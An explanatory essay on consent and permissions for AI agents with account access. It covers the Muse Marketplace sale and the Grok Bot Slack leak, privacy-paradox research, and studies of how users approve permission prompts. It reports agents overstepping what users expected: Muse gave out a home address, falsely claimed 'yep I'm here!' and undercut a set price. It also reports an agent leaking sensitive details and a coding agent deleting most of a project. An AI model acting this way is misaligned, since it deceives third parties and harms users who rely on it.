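# Can consent govern AI assistants with access to people's accounts and messages?

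## What does an AI agent get access to, and what does its user agree to?

An AI agent is an AI assistant that carries out tasks in a user's accounts and apps. A chatbot can write an email to a landlord, but an agent can also find the landlord's last message and send the reply. Both run on the same kind of large language model, the software behind ChatGPT and its rivals. An agent differs by running the model in a loop, which lets it take further steps while the user is doing something else (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Associated Press).

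Consumer AI agents spread quickly in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse in the United States on 22 September, and Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, reports 3 million downloads within days. OpenAI announced its own agents, named dots, a week after Muse's release. These agents are of little use without access to email, messages, calendars, files or payment accounts, and the main safeguard on that access is the user's permission.

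### How an agent reaches a mailbox

An AI agent usually reaches an outside account, such as a mailbox or calendar, through a link called a connector. Setting one up takes a few clicks. *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity* (McAteer, 2026) describes the process for Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. The user searches a catalogue for the service, clicks it, and signs in on the login screen that opens, which completes the connection.

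That sign-in is the account grant, the one-time approval that lets an AI agent into an account with a stated range of powers. The agent usually never sees the user's password. Instead, the mail service issues a digital key with a list of permitted operations, which engineers call scopes. For a mailbox, the main powers are reading, drafting, sending and deleting, and each carries different risks. An agent that can only read can't send messages, but it can copy years of correspondence onto another company's computers. If it can also draft but not send, a person still decides whether each message goes out. An agent that can send writes in the user's name, and the recipient may have no way to tell that the user didn't write the message. An agent that can delete may remove some messages permanently.

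An agent keeps its access after the user approves it once. McAteer also connected his work account for customer support and had the agent check it for new tickets every fifteen minutes. That one login lets the agent check the account 96 times a day for as long as he leaves the connection in place.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment. The model first outputs a search request, which the connector passes to the mailbox. The matching messages come back as text and are added to the model's input. The model then produces the next step, perhaps a look at the calendar, and then a reply to the dentist. Before the reply goes out, the software checks whether sending it needs the user's approval. If it does, the software shows a permission prompt, which is a request to approve one data access or action while the agent is working. The user can approve this one case or, in some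 products, choose an option such as "always allow". That option creates a standing permission, an approval that covers future cases so the software doesn't ask again.

After a task ends, an agent may keep some of what it read as memory, meaning stored notes about the user that it uses in later work. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with context from the user's ChatGPT memory, so it has information about the user before they connect any apps.

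Agents can also reach accounts without connectors. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and can also connect to more than 4,000 apps. Some people give an agent their username and password. A password has no scopes, so an agent that has it can do more or less everything the account holder can. *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes American banks blocking outside agents, including those that customers have given their login details, while the banks explore forms of access they can control.

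On a personal computer, it can be hard to establish whether anyone gave an AI agent access. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that Muse monitored the notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his permission. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said this is possible only if users turn on both Apple's "Full Disk Access" setting and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten says he granted neither. Grantham-Philips reports both accounts, which conflict. Apple has since announced new controls for its Mac operating system.

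### Three agreements that look like one

A person who sets up an agent can make three separate agreements in one sitting.

1. Access: the agent may enter this account, with these powers. This is the account grant.
2. Action: the agent may do this particular thing, such as sending this email. The user agrees through a permission prompt each time, or in advance through a standing permission.
3. Data: the company that runs the agent may keep what passes through it, and may or may not train future models on it.

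Giving an agent access, approving its actions and allowing training are separate choices. Someone who lets an agent read their mailbox can refuse every action it proposes or approve them all in advance. In either case, they may have left on a setting that allows training or switched it off. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has separate headings for "Access and permissions" and "Action review and approvals", while the choice about training is in a ChatGPT setting named "Improve the model for everyone".

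The data agreement is the easiest to miss, because a user may have made it long before using the agent. According to an OpenAI help page, the training setting on personal plans applies to "eligible conversation content", and further restrictions on some apps and connected sources can keep their contents out of training. OpenAI does not train on data from its business and education workspaces by default. To work out whether an email the agent read could be used for training, a user therefore has to know their plan, their training setting, and the rules for that connector. With memory enabled, ChatGPT may also store new notes based on connected material, though some sensitive sources block this.

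Keverenge reports that dots ask for approval before "sensitive" actions, which leaves open what counts as sensitive. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "Custom Rules" for users and a separate check before a dot acts. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the company's business agents need human approval by default for any action that changes something, but the person who builds an agent can change this default. The agent's users may therefore be relying on somebody else's choice.

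Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, compared using an agent to giving someone your keys and a to-do list. The comparison describes the agent's access and actions well, but it leaves out the data agreement, under which the company providing the agent may collect copies of the user's data.

### What the products ask for, and what a user can undo

Muse asks for access permissions during everyday use. Grantham-Philips reports that, according to Meta, Muse learns about users and the people they deal with "based on public information and from what you've chosen to share", and that this information stays secure for each user. People can delete their message history and some other information. Meta also warns that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions".

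Users choose which apps their dots can access, decide what the dots may do alone, and can pause them at any time. ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans include dots for adults in supported regions. In most larger organisations' workspaces, dots have been available since 18 November 2026 unless the employer's administrator opts out. Users can switch off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT, but this does not automatically delete what a dot has already received. They can ask OpenAI to delete it, though their rights vary by where they live. Similarly, a memory summary built from a deleted ChatGPT conversation can survive for 30 more days, according to OpenAI help pages cited in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026).

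*Your AI agent will run your errands* (Mithun MK, 2026) describes agents that now read people's email and fill their shopping carts, including Gemini Spark, from Google, and OpenClaw, a free program that hobbyists run on their own hardware. One of its users, an IT consultant in Bengaluru, has it read his Gmail and summarise the previous day's important messages.

SpaceXAI released a test version of Grok Bot in August. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* found no published documentation specific to the product on how it handles login credentials, which actions need approval, or how it stores and deletes long-term memory. Early users therefore could not have read the terms on these points. SpaceXAI's general terms for business customers set a 30-day limit on keeping data, with exceptions, but did not make clear whether the limit applied to Grok Bot.

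Disconnecting an app in any of these products stops future reading but does little about what the agent has already read. For example, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto says that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in the whole transaction history in less than a second, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Deletion buttons also don't remove messages that the agent has already sent to other people.

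### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb reviews consumer technology in Toronto. In late September, out of curiosity, he let Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing for a Logitech keyboard priced at 15 Canadian dollars. He told Grantham-Philips that he went into it "like a guinea pig". The sequence of events below draws on Grantham-Philips's report, Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report, and CSDN's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, a Chinese account based partly on Robb's screenshots.

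1. Robb let Muse into his Marketplace profile, where he had entered his address as the pickup location, and chose "always allow".
2. On Saturday 26 September a buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still for sale. An answer came at once: "Yep still available!"
3. Muse agreed a price, sent the address and settled on a pickup between eight and ten that evening.
4. At about a quarter past nine Usman reached the apartment building with his wife and daughter, and wrote that he was there. Robb was out. Muse replied "yep I'm here!"
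5. Usman waited 20 minutes and left. An hour later he received an apology from Robb's account, with the excuse of having "got tied up".
6. Robb wrote his own first message to Usman a day later. Until the visit was over he had known nothing of the offer, the deal or the family outside his building.

Sataua (2026), in the Fortune article *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, says the episode raises the question of how much access agents should have. Access explains only part of what happened. Robb meant to give Muse access to his Marketplace account, and the pickup address was there because a sale might need it. How Meta stored or used his data did not affect what happened, and the problem was in the agreement about what Muse could do.

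Robb at first told the Guardian that he had never given Muse permission to share his address with buyers. He later learned that the "always allow" permission had let Muse do so. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) describes this as a standing setting for Marketplace messages. If that is right, the permission covered any message Muse sent through Marketplace, whether it confirmed that an item was available or gave out Robb's home address. Robb had assumed that Muse would still check with him before more consequential steps, such as sharing his address or accepting an offer. CSDN similarly notes that each step in a sale (accepting a price, confirming the deal, giving the address, fixing a time, claiming to be present) may call for a different permission, and raises the question of whether authorising a task means authorising every step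 of it.

David Singleton, who works on AI at Meta, responded that in similar cases reported earlier Muse had usually been following direct instructions, and that it asks for permission when it needs to. Meta's defense has some merit, since a human helper told to sell the keyboard and deal with the messages would probably have given out the pickup address too. But the helper would have mentioned that someone was coming. Robb says he wasn't told about the deal or the visit, and telling him would have spared Usman the trip without any change to the permission. Muse later wrote to Robb, "I never asked for consent", but a language model's apology after the fact is poor evidence of what its permission settings allowed.

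The same trial produced a second, different kind of problem when Muse seemingly suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item. Meta acknowledged to the Associated Press that this was an error. Rewording a permission prompt would not have helped, because Robb had given a clear instruction and the agent did not follow it. Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he says he would consider turning it back on. He has also been trying out Grok Bot.

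### The bank balance in Slack

Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, had connected his bank account to Grok Bot, the agent in the other widely shared mishap of that autumn. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agent posted a "monthly financial audit" under Mac's name in the executive channel of his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. Colleagues could read his checking balance and what he had spent on a home gym in a barn, including the septic tank drains.

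No money was moved, and the leak required only permission to read the bank account and permission to post in Slack. Each permission is easy to defend separately, because a finance assistant has to see the finances and a work assistant has to write to the team. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) traces the leak to Mac's agents sharing one cloud computer. SpaceXAI promotes using several agents. Its launch text, quoted in *Grok Bot* (Tsai, 2026), describes a "chief of staff" bot above specialists for the inbox, expenses and recruiting.

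Robb's permission was too broad within one account. Mac's problem was what could pass between two accounts, which users aren't asked about when they grant access one account at a time.

### What consent would need

Consent in the ordinary sense requires that a person know what they are agreeing to, be able to refuse with bearable consequences, and be able to withdraw their agreement later. It must also be clear what the agreement covers and what it doesn't. Data protection law has its own versions of these conditions, but they predate it and apply equally to lending someone a car.

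Robb's choice was real enough, since he was experimenting with a cheap keyboard. He had some of the knowledge he needed. He could withdraw his consent, and did, though not from Usman's phone. His consent was weakest in what it covered. "Always allow" applies to messages not yet written, to people the user has never heard of, about matters that have not come up. An agent that asked about every message would have much more specific permission but would save its user very little work. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* had already questioned OpenAI's promise for an earlier agent that "you're always in control", asking what happens to the data of the user, their family and their employer. OpenAI repeated the promise word for word when it launched dots.

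People who say they value their privacy still press "always allow". They may be making a deliberate trade, or they may have given up on controlling their data. Better permission prompts would help in only some of these cases. How far can consent govern what AI agents see and do in people's accounts, and what other rules could protect people where it cannot?

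## Do people act against the privacy preferences they state?

Many people tell pollsters they care about their privacy, then hand over personal information for very little. Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for the reported gap between people's stated concern for privacy and what they disclose or permit. Most of the classic evidence for it predates AI agents and comes from online shops, loyalty cards and social networks. It still matters here because people will cite it to argue that users who press "always allow" don't really mind.

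Sources differ slightly on where the term "privacy paradox" comes from. *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2015), a review of the field, credits a 2001 paper by Brown and a 2007 paper by Norberg, Horne and Horne, while Solove's *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) mentions only the 2007 paper. Solove, a law professor, describes how the idea became a political argument. Some commentators treat behaviour as the better guide to what people want. They argue that if shoppers give up their data for a euro, they can't value it much, and lawmakers should leave the market alone. Others reply that behaviour is a poor guide because biases, manipulation and awkward settings distort it. Both sides accept that people's behaviour differs from their stated preferences.

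### What people say

In surveys, people express high concern about their privacy. In 2019, 81% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the risks of companies collecting data about them outweighed the benefits. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) cites that figure as a sign of dissatisfaction. It also cites later surveys in which people placed a high value on privacy, one by Pew in 2023 and one for Canada's privacy commissioner in 2024–25.

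These numbers may be somewhat high. Braunstein, Granka and Staddon (2011) suggest in *Indirect Content Privacy Surveys* that asking directly about privacy can provoke an emotional reaction that biases the answer, and they propose asking indirectly. Even if the 81% is accurate, it reflects people's opinion of the overall exchange between companies and the public. Someone can hold that opinion and still be happy for a particular shop to have their address.

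### What people do

*E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) reports an early experiment involving an automated assistant. In December 2000, 206 people, nearly all of them students, came to a laboratory at Humboldt University in Berlin to shop online for a compact camera or a winter jacket. An animated shopping bot named Luci offered each of them 56 multiple-choice questions and ranked the products by their answers. Some questions were about zoom lenses or jacket sizes, while others had little to do with the purchase, such as how photogenic or conceited the shopper was. Every question had a "no answer" button.

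Beforehand, participants filled in a questionnaire about privacy and signed a statement about where their data would go. In one version, the recipient was an unnamed but reputable European company, and the statement listed the shopper's rights under EU law. In the other, the data would go to an anonymous entity for unknown uses. The version people signed made no measurable difference to how much they told Luci. Spiekermann and colleagues analysed the data of 171 participants, who answered 86% of the questions on average. The most concerned group's response rate was only ten percentage points lower than that of the least concerned group.

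Shoppers who gave fewer answers in Luci's shop risked getting worse recommendations. *Unwillingness to pay for privacy* (Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch, 2010) reports an experiment without that risk. It let 225 students in Berlin buy a DVD from either of two branches of the same retailer, which offered the same films and delivery and had their order forms side by side. Both branches required a name, a postal address and an email address. The "Frankfurt" branch also asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the "Cologne" branch asked only for the year of birth and a favourite colour. When Frankfurt was a euro cheaper, 39 of 42 buyers chose it, and when the prices were equal, 15 of 32 did. In a questionnaire afterwards, 95% of the participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information, and 75% said their interest in data protection was very strong.

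Norberg, Horne and Horne asked people which of 17 items of personal information they would disclose, and later gave them a real opportunity to do so. People disclosed more than they had said they would. The gap was about the same whether the recipient was a bank or a pharmaceutical company, although people might be expected to trust the two differently.

*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2017) reports a field experiment with thousands of MIT students who were choosing digital wallets. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses, and offering some of them free pizza in return sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. The sign-up process also listed the wallets in random order, and the order affected which wallet students chose, often against their stated privacy preferences.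 Giving students more information about the trade-offs didn't help.

People's everyday habits seem to conflict with the privacy preferences they state. Solove cites a 2005 study by Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags, who asked people about their privacy worries and the precautions they took. Among those highly concerned about the collection of details such as their name and address, 87.5% had signed up for a loyalty card using their real details. Of those particularly worried about credit card fraud and identity theft, only about a quarter used credit alerts.

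### How well concern predicts behaviour

People's stated privacy concern has some bearing on what they do. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcılar, 2017) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, covering 166 studies from 34 countries with 75,269 participants. Privacy concern did not predict whether people used social networks, which is consistent with the paradox. But concerned people were less likely to use online services and to share information, and more likely to take steps to protect themselves.

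Yu and colleagues, however, concluded from a 2020 meta-analysis that the privacy paradox exists. Dienlin and Sun (2021) dispute that conclusion in *Does the privacy paradox exist?* and object, among other things, to how Yu and colleagues tested it.

Dienlin and two other researchers also interviewed 1,403 people, a representative sample of the German population, three times, six months apart. People who were more concerned about privacy than others shared slightly less about themselves. People also shared slightly less than usual when they were more concerned than usual. Concern at one interview had no detectable effect on sharing six months later, so the study gives little support to the idea that worry gradually changes people's habits.

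A correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and psychologists conventionally call a correlation of 0.1 small. If privacy concern and sharing of personal information correlate at −0.1, and both follow a bell curve, the more concerned of two people picked at random will share less than the other about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if concern and sharing were unrelated. At −0.3, the figure would be about 60%. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of the variation in sharing that concern accounts for, which is 1% at −0.1. The rest comes from other factors, such as who is asking, what the site is for, what the person's friends do, and measurement error.

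The link is too weak to predict which permissions one user will grant from their survey answer, or to infer how much they care about privacy from the permissions they grant. It still shows up across large numbers of users. If two million users were split evenly into a more concerned and a less concerned group, about 532,000 of the more concerned group would be in the half that shares less, compared with 468,000 of the less concerned group. The true link is probably somewhat stronger than the measured one, because imprecise questionnaires tend to pull correlations towards zero.

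### General attitudes and particular choices

Solove thinks there is no paradox to explain. People state attitudes about privacy in general, he argues, but each choice in these studies is about particular data going to a particular recipient, and it reflects the person's guess about the risk of harm. Someone might give a retailer her address for a dollar because she expects a few catalogues in the post, but she wouldn't sell it to a stalker for the same price. The sale shows that avoiding the risk from this retailer was worth less than a dollar to her, but it doesn't measure how much she values her address, let alone her privacy. People can also value a right they seldom use, or want others to have it.

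One of Solove's better examples is a study led by Zeynep Tufekci of what people put on their social media profiles. Many participants listed their politics, religion and sexual orientation, which most people would call sensitive. Phone numbers are more mundane, yet the odds that a man listed his were three times the odds for a woman. Women may have been trying to avoid unwanted contact, as Solove suggests, which would explain this pattern better than the sensitivity of the information does.

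A choice that looks careless can protect someone's privacy from people whose knowledge would bother them more. An essay in Lawfare gives the example of a woman on a bus who reads *Fifty Shades of Grey* on a Kindle. Amazon can record what she reads, but the other passengers can't see the cover. A researcher who counted only what she reveals to Amazon would misjudge her privacy preferences.

Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, make a similar criticism of surveys. A question such as "how concerned are you about privacy?" doesn't specify who gets the data or what for, so respondents have to supply those details themselves. They had 569 people rate short scenarios that systematically varied the recipient and the use of the data. The ratings depended heavily on both, and much less on whether Alan Westin's well-known classification put the respondent among the privacy fundamentalists,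 the pragmatists or the unconcerned. Even the "unconcerned" thought that the scenarios, on average, fell short of what they expected.

This is good evidence that a general concern score misses most of what people think about privacy. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because the respondents only rated scenarios. They might well ignore these distinctions if a shop offered them a discount.

Solove's argument may also be too broad to test. He says that the same person, facing the same data, recipient and risks, may decide differently at another time, depending on what is on their mind. That is probably true, but if a passing mood counts as a new context, no choice could ever contradict a stated preference, and no study could disprove the claim that there is no paradox. A fairer approach is to set aside results that compare a general attitude with a single act, and keep those in which people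 gave away the same kind of data they had stated a preference about.

### Which results survive

Loyalty cards are weak evidence that people act against their stated privacy preferences, because someone can dislike companies collecting names and addresses and still decide that a supermarket is harmless. The 86% answer rate in Luci's shop is also weak evidence, since many of the answers were about product features like zoom lenses.

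But Spiekermann and colleagues recorded something closer to a fair test. Before the questions began, shoppers saw a page where they could enter their home address or click a second button to continue without it. The page gave no reason for the request. The researchers had already used questionnaire answers to sort participants into four groups. "Identity concerned" people minded revealing their name, address or email, "profiling averse" people minded revealing interests, hobbies or health, and "fundamentalists" minded both. The table combines the people who signed either version of the privacy statement. Its last column shows the share of each group with high disclosure scores. Participants scored higher the more questions they answered and the more intrusive or irrelevant those questions were.

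| Group | People | Gave home address | High disclosure score with Luci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginally concerned | 42 | 27 (64%) | 100% |
| Profiling averse | 45 | 16 (36%) | 78% |
| Identity concerned | 34 | 8 (24%) | 97% |
| Fundamentalists | 50 | 13 (26%) | 78% |

Participants in this study behaved fairly consistently, though people cite it as a classic case of inconsistency. Those who minded being identified were the least likely to give their address, but chatted to Luci almost as freely as unconcerned participants did. Those who minded being profiled told Luci less. Cofone's summary that people with high and low concern disclosed the same amount is therefore too strong.

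Thirteen fundamentalists and eight identity-concerned people still typed in their home address without being given a reason for the request. Some of them may not have been contradicting themselves, because the questionnaire let people say that they would reveal such details "under certain conditions", and a university laboratory might have met those conditions.

The DVD experiment looks different at this level of detail too. After the purchase, Beresford and colleagues asked people how willing they were to give out various details, including their income and favourite colour. At equal prices, all 17 Cologne customers said they were less willing to reveal their income. Of the 15 Frankfurt customers, six were neutral and one was less willing to reveal a favourite colour. That leaves eight people who acted against a preference about the very data in question, with nothing to gain in money or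 time. Put the other way round, 17 of the 25 buyers who minded more about their income chose the shop that didn't ask for it. The near-even split between the shops hides this. (Since the question came after the purchase, some people may have fitted their answers to what they had just done.)

Solove replies that the risk in this experiment was low because European law restricts what a shop can do with an income figure. That explains why someone would reveal it for a euro, but not why the eight revealed it for nothing when they could have avoided even a small risk by picking up the other order form. Inattention seems more likely, although all 13 Frankfurt customers who gave a clear answer were dissatisfied with the shop on privacy, so they had at least noticed the issue by the end.

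An even split among eight people is weak evidence for a theory, and it didn't recur when Preibusch and other colleagues ran a larger experiment with cinema tickets. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Privacy economics* reports that when prices were equal, the seller that asked for less data won between 62% and 83% of the market. Some buyers paid half a euro more to avoid giving their mobile number. Most people seem to protect their data when doing so costs nothing and the alternatives are side by side.

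Norberg, Horne and Horne provide clearer evidence of a gap, because they compared intentions and disclosures for the same items and found that people disclosed more than they had said they would. *Unpacking the intention-behavior gap in privacy decision making*, an experiment on internet-connected devices, reports the opposite: people disclosed less through a settings screen than other participants said they would in a survey. People making the real choice listed fewer benefits than risks. A screen full of privacy settings may bring risks to mind in a way that an ordinary request for information doesn't, which would explain why the two studies found opposite effects. I would not put much weight on either direction as a general rule.

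The effect of wallet order at MIT is the hardest result to reconcile with Solove's argument. The order was random, so it gave students no reason to judge any wallet's risk differently, yet it changed their choices. The pizza result is weaker evidence of a contradiction, since a student can care a great deal about their own privacy and very little about a friend's. It is still troubling because the friends had no say.

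By the same standard, someone who worries about privacy but lets an AI agent into their mailbox contradicts themselves only if they had a preference against giving that agent access to that mailbox. Matt Robb, the keyboard seller, had a specific preference about his address but misunderstood what "always allow" covered. Other users may understand the permission and press the button because it comes first or saves them a few taps. The company that designs the screen decides the order of the buttons and the number of taps. If these sway users as the order of the wallets swayed the MIT students, the button someone pressed is poor evidence of what they wanted.

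## How do people decide what an AI agent may see and do?

In February 2026, 71% of American adults said that the growing use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expected the opposite, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure*. The figures come from Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people, about half of whom used AI chatbots and roughly a quarter of whom did so every day. Given the 71% figure, at least about a fifth of American adults must both use chatbots and expect AI to make their personal information less secure. But using a chatbot is very different from giving an AI agent access to a mailbox, so this is weak evidence about how people decide to grant access to their accounts.

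### Surveys about agents

*Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026), by the consultancy EY, reports a survey of 18,152 people in 23 markets. Two-thirds worried about AI systems being hacked or breached, and in the previous six months 16% had used AI that acts without human intervention. EY concludes that adoption is outpacing confidence. The figures don't show that anyone used such AI despite being worried, because all of the 16% could belong to the third who weren't. The 16% also seems to include passengers in self-driving taxis. About 10% had used an agent to buy something, and 11% let AI refill shopping carts or manage banking tasks.

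A shopping survey reported in HomePage News' *Survey Foretells Future of Brands Marketing to AI Agents* comes closer to a contradiction. In it, 86% of respondents had some concern about AI, and 88% would share personal information with AI tools in return for better product suggestions, so at least 74% gave both answers. However, the 88% agreed only to share at least some information. About a third would share their location, and 32% their email receipts. The survey also recorded only what people said they would do.

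People may be more cautious with shopping agents than their survey answers suggest. Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest* reports that 58% were open to placing orders through an AI assistant but only 6% had done it. That is the reverse of the privacy paradox, though some of the 58% may not have had a suitable agent to try. In Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, three-quarters were uncomfortable with an agent completing a purchase and paying by itself, even within limits they had set. The surveys may disagree less than they seem to, since 53% in the first would require approval before any purchase.

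Most of these survey questions are about AI in general or about shopping. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 20% of Americans had used AI to write an email to somebody and 52% wouldn't consider it, but people can do this without giving the AI access to their email account. *The trust deficit*, by Okta, a company that sells login security, found that 44% of people who don't use AI distrust agents with their personal data.

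### An agent in the family chat

In an experiment, researchers can control what an agent can access and then ask people about it. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 450 people in the United States. Participants first gave real information about themselves, including things they didn't want the others in an upcoming group chat to know. An agent then wrote messages for them in the chat, which was either with two colleagues about the week's work or with two relatives about a family trip. AI programs with mostly scripted lines played the colleagues and relatives.

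The researchers randomly varied the agent's access to information and its independence. Some agents could see all of the participant's information, some could see only what the participant hadn't marked as sensitive, and some could see none. Some needed approval for every message, some needed it only when a separate model detected possibly sensitive content, and some sent everything without asking.

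People whose agent had all their information reported being the most concerned, the least trusting and the least willing to use it. Those who approved only flagged messages were less concerned and more trusting than those who approved every message. They also felt more in control, although they actually had less. People who could only watch reported about as much concern and trust as those who approved every message.

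Zhang and colleagues gave about 150 participants an agent with full access, and in every one of their chats it wrote at least one thing the participant had marked as sensitive. Afterwards, 37% of these participants didn't recognise that this had happened. Among those who approved flagged messages, 68% recognised it, compared with 62% of those who approved everything and 58% of those who could only watch. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer, better-timed prompts help people notice leaks. But with about 50 people in each group, the gap between 68% and 62% is about three people, which could easily be chance.

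More strikingly, nearly four in ten people missed a leak while approving every message. The agent wrote only about five messages per participant, so a long run of prompts can't have worn them down. Perhaps they were careless because the relatives weren't real and the session took 15 minutes. Still, the messages were in plain English and contained facts that the participants had supplied and labelled themselves a few minutes earlier.

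### Where people draw the line

In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 169 Americans what they would be comfortable with an agent disclosing. Each participant judged ten of 60 scenarios, all of which broke ordinary privacy norms. For each scenario, they accepted or rejected each of nine versions of a message. In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about the new routine of a woman who has survived violence from her partner. The mildest version in this scenario was "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing named the woman, the park where she jogs, and the organisation whose meeting she attended.

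Participants took the part of the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about. Some judged messages sent by a human, and others judged the same messages sent automatically by an AI assistant. Participants rejected every version in 13% of the 1,650 sets of answers, accepted every version in 15%, and accepted only some in the remaining 72%.

Whether a human or an AI assistant sent the messages did not significantly affect overall acceptance, but people were less willing to accept versions with names and other identifying details when an AI was sending them. Among recipients, acceptance of the fully identified versions fell by 28 to 30 percentage points when the message was about the sender and by 13 to 15 points when it was about somebody else. In the latter case, recipients also became more willing to accept detailed but anonymous versions.

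Each person's answers also varied a lot between scenarios. On average, a person's answers in two scenarios agreed on 64% of the versions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Approval of one message is therefore a poor guide to what the same person would accept in the next, but a standing permission for messages has to cover both. Scores on a general questionnaire about the need for privacy didn't predict overall acceptance either, though people with high scores were warier of identifying details.

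Guo and colleagues measured how comfortable participants were with hypothetical messages, and no participant had to give up a working assistant to keep a detail private. People's boundaries may change when refusing means losing time.

### What software practitioners report

Programmers have used agents heavily for longer than most people. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They recruited through industry contacts and social media, so people with strong views may be overrepresented in the sample.

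In the survey, 58.9% of respondents said they would never grant an agent access to email or other personal information, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only permissions than other kinds. That preference makes sense for code, because an agent that can't change a file can't break it. But much of the risk of giving an agent access to a mailbox is that it can read the messages.

Practitioners described a mixture of care and shortcuts:

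- 47.7% said they read permission prompts carefully, and 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% approve by default.
- 76.6% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.
- 22.4% refuse blanket permission and want to decide each time.
- 33.6% have become less careful over time.

These answers are all self-reported, and people probably overstate how careful they are. In response to another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, compared with the 47.7% who said they read the prompts carefully.

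The interviews suggest why attention drops. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests repeatedly. Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeats the purpose of a faster tool. A third, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, said they wouldn't read anything.

### What users approve in practice

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when the agent presented a plan for its work, users rejected it 39% of the time, although some of those rejections may have been requests for changes.

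Many users had also switched off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. At some point, 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions the agent uses to operate the computer. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written their own rules allowing such commands without a prompt. Few of these rules allowed every command, but many let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Some users may not have realised this.

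Broad approvals sometimes lead to harm. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of these reports, 158 involved confirmed harm to somebody, and the rest were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set, and reviewed its output.

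Problems with user review were counted as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt lacked enough information to judge the action (a few reports had both problems). One user of the coding agent Cursor switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

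The 80 cases aren't enough to judge how dangerous automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions ran the same way without incident. The cases make up 28% of the reports. Around a quarter of Claude Code sessions ran without approval prompts, and if the same were true of all the products, 28% would be close to the share expected if automatic approval added no risk. This comparison is rough because the reports cover 13 products and two years. The reports are more useful for learning how approvals fail than for estimating how often they do.

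### Why repeated approval is poor evidence

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps happening without consequence, as when people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. Approval fatigue comes from the effort of deciding. After enough requests, people say yes to avoid that effort. Both produce a long record of approvals, but so does careful reading when nearly every request is harmless.

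An approval rate of 97% can't show whether people are reading the prompts, so Anthropic's inference that many users click reflexively needs other support. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a user who rejects every dangerous prompt and approves the rest has an approval rate of 99%, while a user who rejects only one in seven of the dangerous prompts has a rate of about 99.9%.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

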